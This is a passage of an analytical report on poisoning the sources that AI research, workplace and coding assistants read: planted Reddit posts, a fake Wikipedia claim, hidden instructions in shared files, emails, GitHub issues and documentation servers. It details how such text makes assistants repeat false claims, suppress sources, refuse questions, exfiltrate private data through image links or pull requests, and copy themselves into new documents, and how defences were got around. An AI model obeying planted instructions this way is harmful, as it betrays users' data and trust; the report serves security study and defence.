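Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment on medical supplements, where a bad recommendation could hurt someone. They collected posts from subreddits such as r/Supplements and r/Peptides in which people were deciding whether to take something. They kept the posts about compounds with little good evidence behind them and had a model rewrite each one as a question for a research agent, which gave 460 questions. The planted snippet was written as a personal account of being disappointed by the compound and getting better results from an invented one.

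The planted text reached Co-STORM in 99 of the 460 runs (21.5%). The invented compound appeared in 46 reports, or 46.5% of the exposed runs and 10% of all runs. Exposure was much lower than in the main test because the questions covered many different compounds, so fewer of them led to the same page.

Zhang and colleagues describe the 10% as reports that recommend the fake compound, but they counted mentions. In their published example, the report said that some people who got no benefit had switched to the fake compound and done better. A reader might well act on that, but it is weaker than a recommendation.

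### Commercial agents

Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research the 176 questions and recorded which pages the agents cited. They did not attack either agent. Only OpenAI and Google can insert text into the search results before these agents read them, so an attack would have required posting the planted text publicly, which the researchers considered unethical.

User-generated content (UGC) made up 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%), but only 3 of the 748 citations from OpenAI's agent (0.4%). Gemini cited 102 UGC pages for more than one question on the same topic, and it cited one YouTube video about canceling Xfinity for 19 questions.

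Gemini therefore returns to the same public pages much as the open-source agents do. It is unknown whether it would repeat a sentence planted on one of those pages. Judging by its citations, OpenAI's agent looks much less exposed, but it may have read Reddit threads without citing them.

The attack results may also not hold for newer models, since they all come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. A newer model might look up the invented restaurant, find no address or reviews, and leave it out. Or it might still repeat the name, because newer models don't resist every kind of planted text better than older ones.

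The simulation also assumes that the planted text stays up. On the real Reddit, a moderator might delete the comment before Google indexes it, or Google might stop ranking the thread. Zhang and colleagues tested neither possibility, so their numbers apply only to comments that stay up and still appear in search results.

### Testing three defences

The simplest defence is to stop reading user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight platforms in Co-STORM, which keeps out any text planted there. Co-STORM didn't search for replacement pages, so it wrote its reports from 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, with 12.9 citations instead of 14.9.

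Zhang and colleagues argue that blocking makes the reports worse, but they measured very little loss. A language model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average was 4.26 out of 5 with blocking and 4.30 without. They respond that such grades mostly reflect how well the model writes, and that a well-written report can score highly even if its sources are poor. That seems right, but it also means the experiment doesn't measure how much readers would lose. A better test would check whether the recommended restaurants were any good, or whether the instructions for canceling Xfinity worked.

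An attacker could also get around a fixed blocklist of platforms by moving to Xfinity's customer forum or any other unlisted site that accepts comments.

A second approach is to filter what the agent reads. Perplexity filters, which discard hard-to-predict text, catch attacks that tune a text numerically, because the tuning tends to produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 ordinary snippets with 300 that contained planted text, matched for length. The snippets with planted text were easier to predict, because GPT-4o-mini writes smooth advertising copy while people on Reddit write in fragments and slang. A perplexity filter would therefore tend to discard the real posts and keep the planted ones.

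Reversing the filter, so that it discards unusually smooth text, wouldn't help much. The three methods in this test scored between 0.62 and 0.68, where the score is the probability that a method ranks a random planted text as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A filter strict enough to catch most planted text would therefore also remove many genuine posts.

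The agent could instead ask a language model to judge each snippet. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls if the agent checked only user-generated content, and 33% to 61% if it checked every page. They didn't test how well this defence would work, so their results don't rule it out.

In their final test, Zhang and colleagues used software that scores similarity of meaning to compare each successfully poisoned report with a clean report on the same question. The average scores were 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent. Pairs of clean reports on *different* questions about the same topic scored 0.72 to 0.80. They conclude that a poisoned report doesn't stand out.

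This comparison is a little unfair to the defence, because two reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. Still, overall similarity is a poor way to find one invented name in a report of about 550 words. Listing the products that appear only when the agent can read UGC might work better, although it would also flag good local restaurants that only Reddit users mention.

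### Stoner's invented championship

WARP provides much better evidence about forums than about wikis. Wikipedia was one of five smaller platforms that together supplied only 6% to 9% of the user-generated pages the agents retrieved. The best-known test on Wikipedia is Stoner's card-game stunt, which used a real edit and real chatbots.

Stoner paid about $12 for the web address 6nimmt.com, named after *6 nimmt!*, a German card game from 1994. The site carried one press release, written by a language model, which falsely announced that Stoner had won the game's world championship in Munich in January 2025. Stoner then added a paragraph about the win to the game's Wikipedia article and cited the press release. The work took about twenty minutes. When Stoner asked several chatbots who the world champion was, they gave Stoner's name.

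Stoner was relying on a *circular citation*, in which sources appear to confirm each other but all go back to the same unsupported claim. Stoner had written both the Wikipedia paragraph and the press release it cited, so the paragraph looked reliable because it had a source, and the press release did because Wikipedia had reported the same thing.

A toy calculation shows why agreement between pages can be misleading. Suppose you think a claim has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. You then find a source that is five times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. The odds become 5 to 4, or about 56%. A second, independent source of the same quality raises them to 25 to 4, or about 86%. If the second source only copied the first, it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 56%. A reader who counts the copy as independent evidence becomes far too confident,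 and so would a model that treats agreement between pages as confirmation.

Wikipedia editors call a similar problem *citogenesis*, a name from the webcomic xkcd. Usually someone adds an unsourced claim to an article, a journalist copies it without checking it, and an editor later cites the journalist as the source. Stoner created the outside source first, so no journalist had to copy the claim.

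It isn't clear how much the Wikipedia edit contributed. Stoner set up the website and the edit together and reports no test of either one alone. In a thread titled *I won a championship that doesn't exist* on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the developer Simon Willison described getting a similar result without editing Wikipedia. In September 2024, he called a humpback whale near Half Moon Bay, California, "Teresa T" in a blog post and a YouTube caption. He says that for a few weeks, any chatbot with web search would confidently give that as the whale's name. But Willison's blog is well known, and a new website might have needed a Wikipedia edit to get the same result.

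About five hours after Willison's comment, another reader asked Google who had named the whale. Google's answer credited Willison but also attributed the phrase "championship that doesn't exist" to him, apparently by mixing up the whale with the thread's title. Nobody had planted that error. If the reader's report is right, an ordinary forum discussion changed an AI-written answer within hours.

Several people in the thread objected that the trick has little to do with AI, since someone who searched for the champion would have found the same two pages and might have believed them too. Others replied that a person who visits 6nimmt.com can see that the site consists of a single press release and may get suspicious, whereas a chatbot repeats the claim in the same confident tone it uses for everything else. Both points seem right to me. The false claim would fool some people either way, but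 the chatbot hides clues that would have warned others.

The test was also easy in that Stoner picked a question that very few web pages answer, so almost nothing competed with the false claim. One commenter said it would be more impressive to convince a chatbot that the United States had won the 2023 World Cup. The game's publisher seems to have held a world championship since 2024, with other winners, although Stoner believed there wasn't one. The Munich event and Stoner's title were still made up.

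### How editors and moderators responded

Stoner says the paragraph had been on Wikipedia since early 2025 and disappeared within minutes of the article about the stunt being published in late April 2026. No other source confirms these dates. If they are right, the false claim stayed on a quiet page for more than a year, until its author confessed.

Reddit moderators were already dealing with people who try to influence AI answers without admitting it. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers restricted posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The community has roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies sell many of them as treatments that regulators haven't approved. The moderators wrote that "companies are using us for AEO", as quoted in 404 Media's *Companies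 Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. AEO stands for AI-engine or answer-engine optimization, which means getting a product into chatbots' answers. Members can still discuss these treatments, but only in weekly shared threads, according to TechSpot's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*.

Fewer separate threads give moderators less to watch and spammers fewer places to post, but the rule also applies to members with honest questions. It may also help an attacker by gathering the discussion onto a few pages that searches might return repeatedly.

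Zhang and colleagues write that a supplements community changed its moderation after publicity about their work. The dates don't fit that well, since the r/biohackers restriction came before 404 Media's article about WARP. The moderators also gave their own experience with spam as the reason. The restriction is better seen as separate evidence that companies were already trying something similar. It doesn't show that they succeeded, because the moderators described what the companies posted, not what chatbots then told people.

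One of the moderators later gave 404 Media an example. Somebody posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses and asked for advice about their cholesterol. After the thread had attracted comments, the poster edited the post to add a link to the app, supposedly because people kept asking for it. The moderator believed that the app's creators were behind the thread and had used bots to write some of the comments, and eventually deleted the thread.

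A moderator who checked that post when it first appeared would have found no link in it. To catch such edits, moderators would have to keep rechecking old threads, including the popular ones that search engines return most often. Even then, Zhang told 404 Media, the wording of a comment may not show that it was planted, because real people recommend restaurants too. Reddit's spokesperson said the company has systems for detecting coordinated manipulation and will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human is behind them. That check could stop a bot but not a marketer who types the comment by hand.

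## What can a planted document do inside a company's shared drive or internal wiki?

Far fewer people can write to a company's shared drive than to Reddit, but an assistant that searches the drive can often also read private email, contracts and financial reports. Researchers have shown on Microsoft's and Google's products that one planted document can make such an assistant give a false answer, hide the true one or refuse to answer. It can also make the assistant send private files to a stranger or copy the planted text into new documents.

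### Reading rights and the confused deputy

Workplace assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot are supposed to answer an employee's question only from files the employee is allowed to open. That rule should stop Copilot from showing a salesperson the board's minutes, but it doesn't depend on who wrote the files or whether they are true.

The gap is an old one in computer security. A *confused deputy* is a program that has more rights than an attacker and that the attacker can trick into using those rights for them. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988, long before language models. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, applied the idea to Copilot using an invented company that sells fleece jackets. Bob is its executive sales director, Alice is a regional sales manager, and Eve is a saleswoman who works under Alice. Suppose that their shared drive also holds a confidential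 takeover plan:

| File | Who can edit it | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's sales report | Alice | Alice, Bob, Eve |
| Eve's sales report | Eve | Alice, Bob, Eve |
| Takeover plan | Bob | Bob |

When Bob asks Copilot about jacket sales, the software confirms that he may open all three files. Copilot then has Bob's access rights while it reads a text that Eve wrote. If Eve's report contains false figures, Bob may get a false answer, which is a failure of *integrity*. If it contains instructions to send parts of the takeover plan to Eve, and Copilot follows them, that is a failure of *confidentiality*. Neither case breaks a permission, because Eve edited only her own file and Copilot opened only files that Bob may open.

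Tighter reading rights would limit the second kind of damage, because Copilot can't leak a file that Bob can't open. They would prevent the first kind only by hiding Eve's report from Bob, but companies set up shared drives so that colleagues can read each other's work. To protect the answer, the software would need a way to identify whose sales figures are official. Ordinary file permissions don't record that, though signed or labelled documents might.

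### A false report, alone and with instructions

In the example, Alice's report lists fourth-quarter revenue of $50.5 million across three regions, with sales rising in all of them, and includes a proposal to expand. Eve writes a similar-looking report with revenue of $10.5 million, falling sales in every region, and an announcement that the company will close its operations in the area.

The false report alone failed because Copilot described both reports to Bob, named their authors and linked to them. RoyChowdhury and colleagues reason that Bob would get suspicious and people would start asking questions about Eve's document. Many of the laboratory studies would have counted the same answer as a success for the attacker.

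Eve then added an instruction to prioritize her document over all others. Copilot now gave Bob only her version and never mentioned Alice's report, even though Eve had no permission to edit or delete that report. The instruction worked at the beginning, middle or end of the file. Here indirect prompt injection supports knowledge poisoning, because the instruction makes Copilot ignore the competing evidence and answer from the false figures.

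Another instruction made Copilot leave out the link to its source, so Bob could no longer see that the figures came from Eve. A further instruction marked the contents as confidential, and Copilot then refused to answer any question about jacket sales, even though Alice's report was still there and Bob was allowed to read it.

PoisonedRAG needs texts written for each target question, while Eve's instruction can affect the answer to any question that retrieves her report. She still has to write a report on the right topic, but she doesn't have to guess Bob's wording.

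RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how quickly each attack took effect but not how often it failed. Some of the sample answers they published combine Eve's falling trends with Alice's dollar figures, so either Copilot mixed up the two reports or the samples aren't exact transcripts. The tests date from 2024, and Microsoft has changed Copilot's models since.

They also argue that an answer without a link leaves Bob with two bad options, to trust it or to throw it away. Throwing it away doesn't seem so bad. If Copilot normally links to its sources, a missing link is a warning, and Bob can search the drive by hand. The risk is greater for people who rarely look at the links.

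An internal wiki could make the false report more effective. On the drive, Eve added a second file next to Alice's, so Copilot had two versions to show. If Alice's report were a wiki page that the whole sales team could edit, Eve could change the numbers on that page. Copilot would then find only one version, and Eve would not need to write any instructions for it. The page history would show her edit, but someone would have to check the history to see it.

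### How quickly the answers changed

Copilot searches a stored index, so a new file takes a while to affect its answers. To measure the delay, RoyChowdhury and colleagues put 100 to 500 genuine documents on a topic in a drive on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared company files. They added planted documents equal to 1% or 10% of that number, then asked Copilot the same question repeatedly until the answer changed.

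| Effect on Copilot's answer | Shortest delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the true report | 74 seconds | 406 seconds |
| Leaves out the link to the source | 213 seconds | 687 seconds |
| Refuses to answer | 284 seconds | 712 seconds |

Delays were shortest with 100 genuine documents and one planted document, and longest with 500 and 50. With planted documents at 1%, the delay for the first attack grew from 74 to 336 seconds as the number of genuine documents grew fivefold. These figures can't reliably be extrapolated to a company with a million files, because the researchers added the genuine documents for the test, and part of the delay may be the time Copilot took to index them. In a working company, the genuine files would mostly be indexed already.

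When Eve could open only half of the 500 genuine documents, the first attack took 587 seconds instead of 336, with five planted documents in both cases. This is hard to explain, because Eve's reading rights shouldn't affect how fast Copilot indexes her file. The delays may vary a lot from run to run, and the paper gives no margin of error.

Copilot also kept using text after it was deleted. When Eve deleted her whole file, Copilot used it for about 42 more seconds and gave Bob a dead link as the source. When she deleted the false text but kept the file, Copilot used the text for about 74 more seconds. Genuine documents lasted longer, at 164 seconds for a deleted file and 183 seconds for deleted text. If someone shares a salary list by mistake and deletes it a moment later, a colleague may still be able to get its contents from Copilot for almost three minutes.

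An attacker who wants to plant a lie and then remove the evidence would have very little time, because Bob would have to ask his question within a 42-second window. But these timings come from one small shared drive used for testing, and a larger or busier system could take much longer to update.

Copies in other documents are likely to last far longer than the index does. If Bob pastes Copilot's answer into a planning document and shares it, the false figures appear under the name of the executive sales director, and Copilot can retrieve them for the next person who asks. Eve can delete her original, and if Copilot left out the source link, nothing in Bob's document leads back to her. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a cascading attack, and it needs no further instructions because Bob copies the false figures himself.

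### A shared document that sends data out

So far the planted document has changed only what Bob reads. In June 2025, the security firm Noma Security found a way to use one to steal files through Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant for companies. Noma called the flaw GeminiJack and published it on December 8, 2025, after Google had fixed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes the attack roughly as follows:

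1. The attacker shares a Google document with an employee, or sends an email or calendar invitation. Hidden in it are instructions for Gemini.
2. An employee later runs an ordinary search on a related topic.
3. Gemini retrieves the attacker's text along with the genuine results. It obeys the instructions and searches the company's email, calendars and documents for sensitive terms.
4. Gemini puts what it finds into the web address of an image on the attacker's server, and includes the image in its answer.
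5. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request carries the data to the attacker.

An employee can trigger the attack without opening the attacker's document. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, a search for the company's budgets could set it off and still return the budgets, so the employee would have little reason to suspect anything. In the company's network traffic, the theft looks like a browser loading a picture.

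How much an attacker could steal depended partly on which sources the company had connected to Gemini Enterprise. Administrators choose these sources, and every later question can draw on anything in them that the employee is allowed to read. A company that had connected only its product manuals would have had much less to lose than one that had connected everyone's email.

Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that it had dealt with the flaw. It changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval and indexing systems. It also separated the assistant from Vertex AI Search, another Google product with the same weakness, so the two no longer share language-model workflows.

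Noma wrote that the fix addresses the underlying confusion between instructions and content. That is a strong claim, given David C's doubts about a complete fix, and outsiders can't easily check it. Sasi Levi, Noma's head of security research, told SC Media that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details, so even Noma didn't know what Google had changed (*Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*).

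Similar flaws have turned up in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on EchoLeak, a flaw that let researchers at Aim Security bypass the protections meant to stop anyone else from reaching a user's files. In December 2026, Cato AI Labs described three more, under the name ReLeak. An attacker only had to send an email, which Copilot retrieved when the recipient later asked it for something else, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Copilot searches inboxes as well as shared drives, and anyone who knows a user's address can send email to that user's inbox.

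Of the three ReLeak attacks, one got the data out through an image address, as GeminiJack had a year earlier, another through a link to a saved file, and the third through a piece of code. According to Microsoft's documentation, a sandbox, which is a closed-off environment for running code, was supposed to block outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft patched the three routes between September 17 and November 15, 2026.

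A vendor can close these exits one at a time without solving prompt injection. If the assistant can't load outside images or contact outside servers, it can't send a file to an attacker, even when it follows an injected instruction to steal one. Closing the exits is worthwhile, but it wouldn't have helped Bob, because the false sales figure reached him in the answer he asked for and no data had to leave the company.

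### A document that copies itself

Bob's pasted figures spread a false statement. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed in July 2026 that Copilot for Word could spread the attacker's instructions too.

Copilot for Word can draft or edit a document using other files as source material. Måløy's own account of the flaw, *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026), gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has broken into. The employee gives it to Copilot as a source for a financial report. Hidden instructions in the analysis make Copilot change figures in the report and copy the same instructions into it. A colleague later uses that report as a source for another one, and the process repeats. By then, deleting the attacker's original file wouldn't stop the spread.

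In Måløy's demonstration, instructions hidden in a document made Copilot quietly halve the financial figures in a report. The instructions were in small white text on a white background, which a person looking at the page can't see. Word removes this formatting before passing the text to the model, so Copilot can still read the instructions. Copilot can also find the planted file without the employee choosing it, while searching their OneDrive (Microsoft's online file storage) for relevant material, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*.

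Måløy calls this an AI worm, after the computer worms that spread from machine to machine. An earlier demonstration, Morris II, copied planted instructions between AI email assistants, and Måløy believes this one is among the first to do so through ordinary documents in a mainstream office suite. Unlike a computer worm, though, the text doesn't spread on its own, as The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* points out. Each new copy requires someone to draft or edit with Copilot while an infected file is among the sources.

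A toy calculation suggests that planted text would spread best through templates, standard reports and other files that people use as starting points. Let *n* be the average number of later documents for which Copilot uses an infected file as a source, and *p* the probability that it copies the planted instructions each time. Each infected file then produces an average of R = *n* × *p* new ones. If people reuse a popular template three times and Copilot copies the instructions half the time, R is 1.5. After four rounds, one infected file has led to about 12 new ones, about five of them in the fourth round. If people reuse an ordinary memo once, with the same chance of copying, R is 0.5, and the expected total is one new file before the chain dies out. Neither *n* nor *p* is known for a real company.

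Microsoft tried twice to stop the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Måløy reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| March 31 | Microsoft confirms the behaviour |
| April 3 | Microsoft releases a new editing mode in Copilot |
| April 9 | Måløy's original wording no longer works, but a new set of instructions does |
| July 14 | Microsoft moves Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5 |
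| July 15 | Måløy gets the attack to work again, on the still newer GPT-5.6 |
| July 28 | Måløy publishes, 144 days after the first report, with the attack still working |

The first fix lasted less than a week. It stopped the text that Måløy had sent to Microsoft, which is little evidence that it would stop other texts with the same aim. Måløy's attack still worked on July 15, after the model upgrade, but a newer model may have made it fail more often. Microsoft may also have changed Copilot for Word since July.

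Måløy explains that detection is difficult because the model has to read a text to judge whether it is safe, and by then the text is already influencing the judgement. Putting a second model in front of the first just moves the problem to the second model, which also has to read the text. This is a good reason to doubt that any detector will catch everything, but a weaker reason to think that detectors are useless. A second model that can only accept or reject a file cannot change a report, and the attacker would have to fool both models with the same text.

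Microsoft told customers to be cautious with unknown content and to review what Copilot produces, and Måløy gives similar advice. Microsoft also said its defences block malicious instructions at several points. But review is hard because a reader can't see white text on a white page, and a halved revenue figure looks like any other number unless someone compares it with the source. If employees have to check every figure that way, they lose much of the time Copilot was supposed to save.

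### Insiders and outside contributors

Eve is an insider, while the attackers in GeminiJack and the Word example can be outsiders. RoyChowdhury and colleagues argue that companies selling these assistants focus on outsiders and give too little attention to employees.

As an employee, Eve knows what the sales director is likely to ask and what an official report looks like, and she can test her text by asking Copilot the question herself. But the drive lists her as the file's owner, so she could lose her job if anyone traces the answer back to the file.

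If Eve emailed Bob the false figures, he would know that they came from a junior saleswoman and might ask Alice about them. With Copilot, he gets the figures as the answer to his own question, without Alice's report beside them and perhaps without Eve's name.

A stranger knows less about the company but risks almost nothing. They don't need an account there and, as Måløy put it, "only need to share a malicious document with the victim". They usually can't test the attack on the company's own system, but they can buy the same product and practise on that.

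One weakness of outside text is that the company's software can often tell where it came from. Earlier in 2026, Måløy had found that emails from outside could make Copilot in Outlook show wrong meeting times, include internal material in replies to the attacker, or report a cyberattack that wasn't happening. According to iTnews, Microsoft's fix works only if the company has switched on a setting that marks external senders.

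The self-copying document gets around that kind of label. The market analysis comes from outside, but the report that Copilot writes from it belongs to an employee, so the report looks internal to anyone who opens it and passes as internal in any software that checks its owner. To stay useful after the first copy, the label would have to carry over to every document that Copilot writes from labeled text.

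### Demonstrations and incidents

All the attacks described above were demonstrations by researchers. Cato AI Labs knows of no real attack that used ReLeak, and Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed EchoLeak before any customers were affected. News reports on GeminiJack describe Noma's demonstration and mention no victims.

Even so, the OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes the flaw as a malfunction that "directly led to harm". The entry contains AI-generated text, and its wording seems to present a possible attack as one that happened. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database could easily overestimate how many companies have lost data this way.

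The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody has tried these attacks, because they can go unnoticed. In the GeminiJack attack, the employee got a normal answer and no security alarms went off, so a company that had lost files this way might not know it. A false figure in a report could pass for an ordinary error.

Microsoft found 31 companies attempting something close to this. They tried to plant lasting recommendations in people's AI assistants, a practice Microsoft calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. The companies used web links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, and some prompts included an instruction to remember the company favourably in later conversations. The text entered individual users' assistants when they clicked a link, not through a shared drive.

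## How do code repositories and software documentation pass planted text to coding assistants?

A coding assistant often has a developer's passwords and can run commands on their computer, so planted text can do more harm here than in a chatbot. The assistant reads a project's code, bug reports, manuals and setup notes, and strangers can write some of these documents. They can plant a code example that puts a security hole into new software, or an instruction that makes the assistant give away private files.

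### What the assistant reads

Most public projects keep their code in a *repository*, a folder that stores every past version, on a site such as GitHub. The *README* is the repository's introductory page. An *issue* is a bug report or request, and a *pull request* is a proposed change that takes effect only if a maintainer merges it. These are the usual arrangements for public projects:

| Text | Who can write it | Who reviews it | Whose assistants read it |
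|---|---|---|---|
| Source files | Maintainers; outsiders through pull requests | Maintainers, before merging | Those of developers who use or work on the code |
| README files | Maintainers; outsiders through pull requests | Maintainers, before merging | Mostly those of visitors |
| Issues, pull request descriptions and comments | Anyone with an account | Usually nobody before they appear | Mostly the maintainers' own |
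| Instruction files for AI agents | Maintainers; outsiders through pull requests | Maintainers, before merging | Those of anyone working on the project |
| Package documentation | Whoever publishes the package | Usually nobody outside the project | Those of developers who install it |
| Documentation servers | Library owners or volunteer contributors | Varies by service | Those of every developer who connects to the server |

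*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) points out that READMEs and issues expose different people to attack. Planted text in a README reaches visitors' assistants, but it usually takes a dishonest maintainer to put it there. Anyone can write an issue, and the maintainers' own agents read it, often while holding credentials for the project.

GitHub never displays HTML comments, which are notes inside a page's raw text, but most agents receive the raw text. If an attacker plants instructions in an HTML comment in a bug report, a maintainer can see an ordinary report while the project's agent reads the hidden instructions.

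Files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md hold instructions for coding agents. They typically cover coding conventions, the project's structure and how to run its tests, according to *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026). Agents are supposed to follow these files, so an attacker who plants a line in one doesn't have to trick the agent into treating it as an instruction.

### Copying a vulnerable example

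Some coding assistants retrieve example functions from a corpus of code and show them to the model before it writes a new one. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, tested what happens when some of the examples are unsafe. They took 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python from a public collection of real security flaws. Each function came in a vulnerable and a repaired version, with a description of what it does.

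The corpus held all the repaired versions. An attacker who knew which function the developer would ask for then added the vulnerable functions that best matched the request. The retriever picked one example, the model wrote the function, and a second model judged whether the result was vulnerable. The table shows the share of generated functions judged vulnerable, for a retriever that searches by meaning and one that searches by keywords.

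| Model | Meaning, none planted | Meaning, one planted | Meaning, nine planted | Keywords, none planted | Keywords, one planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 34% | 37% | 22% | 28% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 29% | 48% | 53% | 27% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 25% | 44% | 50% | 28% | 33% |

Lin and colleagues found that planting one example raised the share of CodeLlama's code that was vulnerable from 29% to 48%, an increase of 19 percentage points. In their abstract, they write that one planted example can compromise up to 48% of the generated code, a figure that includes the 29% baseline.

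With one function planted, the meaning-based retriever picked a vulnerable example for only 38% of requests. If the attack had no effect on the other 62%, GPT-4o's share of vulnerable functions must have risen by about 42 points within that 38% to produce the overall rise of 16 points. That would mean the model copied the flaw quite often when given a vulnerable example.

The results for the keyword retriever are harder to believe. It picked a vulnerable example for about 5% of requests, yet the share of vulnerable functions rose by 5 or 6 points for three of the models. Almost every vulnerable example it retrieved would have had to make an otherwise safe function vulnerable, so part of the rise is probably noise.

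Lin and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts by hand and found that only 77% to 81% were correct. This makes the individual percentages unreliable, but it doesn't account for the difference between them. If the judge were wrong 20% of the time in both directions, a true share of 10% would be measured as 26%, and a true share of 37% as 42%. GPT-4o's real increase would then be 27 points instead of the measured 16. The errors could still exaggerate the effect if the judge was more likely to flag code that resembled the planted examples.

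The attacker's knowledge of the request mattered far more than the number of planted functions. When the attacker didn't know what developers would ask for, planting about 2,400 functions, equal to a fifth of the corpus, raised the share of vulnerable code by only 6 to 10 percentage points with the meaning-based retriever.

The functions in that study had flaws left by their original programmers, whereas in *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) the attacker chooses the flaw. The researchers took a repaired function for the expected task and changed how it handled outside input, so that dangerous input could reach a sensitive operation such as a database query. They then added comments claiming that the code was secure.

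They planted 85 such functions in a corpus of 12,053, one per task, covering ten kinds of flaw in Java and C. All 85 ranked in the top three results for their tasks. Across three models, the generated code contained the chosen flaw 80% to 93% of the time. With CodeGuarder, a defence that adds relevant security advice to the prompt, the attack still worked 40% to 71% of the time.

The higher success rate makes sense, since each planted function was a close copy of good code for the same task. The attacker still has to guess the task, and somebody has to put the function in the corpus. Gadey and colleagues assume that developers build these corpora from public code without inspecting every entry. An assistant that searches only its own project would not find the planted function unless somebody had already added it there.

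Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem either. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, planted examples barely changed how closely the new code resembled the correct function. A download page can work correctly for honest users and still let an attacker read other files on the server.

### Obeying an instruction with the developer's credentials

Unlike a vulnerable function, which does harm only after someone uses it in a program, an instruction can take effect as soon as the assistant reads it. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on assistants connected to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to outside tools. In the demonstration, the user had a public repository and several private ones. The attacker opened an issue in the public repository and wrote instructions in it.

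The user then asked the assistant, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The assistant followed the planted instructions, read the private repositories, and put what it found in a public pull request. The leaked details included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. By default, the Claude app asks the user to approve each action, but Invariant Labs says many people choose "Always Allow".

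This is another example of the confused deputy problem, and it put at risk anyone whose assistant could read both strangers' issues and private repositories. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison describes three conditions that together make such a theft possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. An assistant that could read only the Pac-Man repository would have had nothing private to leak.

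Invariant Labs argue that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching its server, because the server carried out the assistant's requests. GitHub has nevertheless added several protections. In August 2025, it announced a check that blocks passwords and keys in requests involving public repositories (GitHub, 2025). The check presumably wouldn't block other private information, such as a salary.

In December 2025, GitHub began removing hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model reads them, but this doesn't affect visible instructions. GitHub also introduced an optional lockdown mode, which shows the assistant only text from people who have permission to change the repository's code. Lockdown would have blocked the Pac-Man issue, but an agent that sorts bug reports from the public can't do its job without reading them.

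Lockdown mode also had a flaw. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that the software could store one user's access rights and apply them to another, so it could treat an outsider's text as a trusted contributor's.

A similar attack worked on GitHub's own agents in 2026. In *GitLost*, Levi describes how an issue written to look like a request from a sales executive led an automated agent to fetch the README of a private repository and post it in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but Levi got past them by changing the wording.

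The attack worked only if an organization had given the agent access to its private repositories as well as its public one. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported in July 2026 that there was no code fix. *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, from Kiteworks, says GitHub later updated its documentation, but Levi's firm, Noma, says the design flaw remains.

Someone has also used this kind of weakness in a real attack, not just a demonstration. The makers of Cline, a popular coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort new issues in their repository. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run commands and edit files. The researcher Adnan Khan publicly disclosed the flaw on February 9, 2026.

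Eight days later, an unknown attacker used it to publish an unauthorized version of Cline, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). For about eight hours, every developer who updated Cline also got OpenClaw, an AI agent they hadn't asked for. The attacker also needed other weaknesses to get from the issue to the release. The affected developers had never opened that issue or used an assistant that read it.

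### Shared documentation

Documentation servers give coding assistants current manuals for the software libraries a project uses. One server, Context7, let library owners add special instructions for AI assistants and passed them on unchanged. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. In Noma's test, a planted entry made an assistant send a developer's stored passwords to the attacker and then delete local files.

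Developers had downloaded Context7's software more than 8 million times. Fewer people than that were at risk, because one developer may download the software many times, and a planted entry reaches only those whose assistants look up that library. Noma reported the flaw on February 18, 2026, and Context7's operator, Upstash, released a fix five days later. There is no evidence that anyone exploited it.

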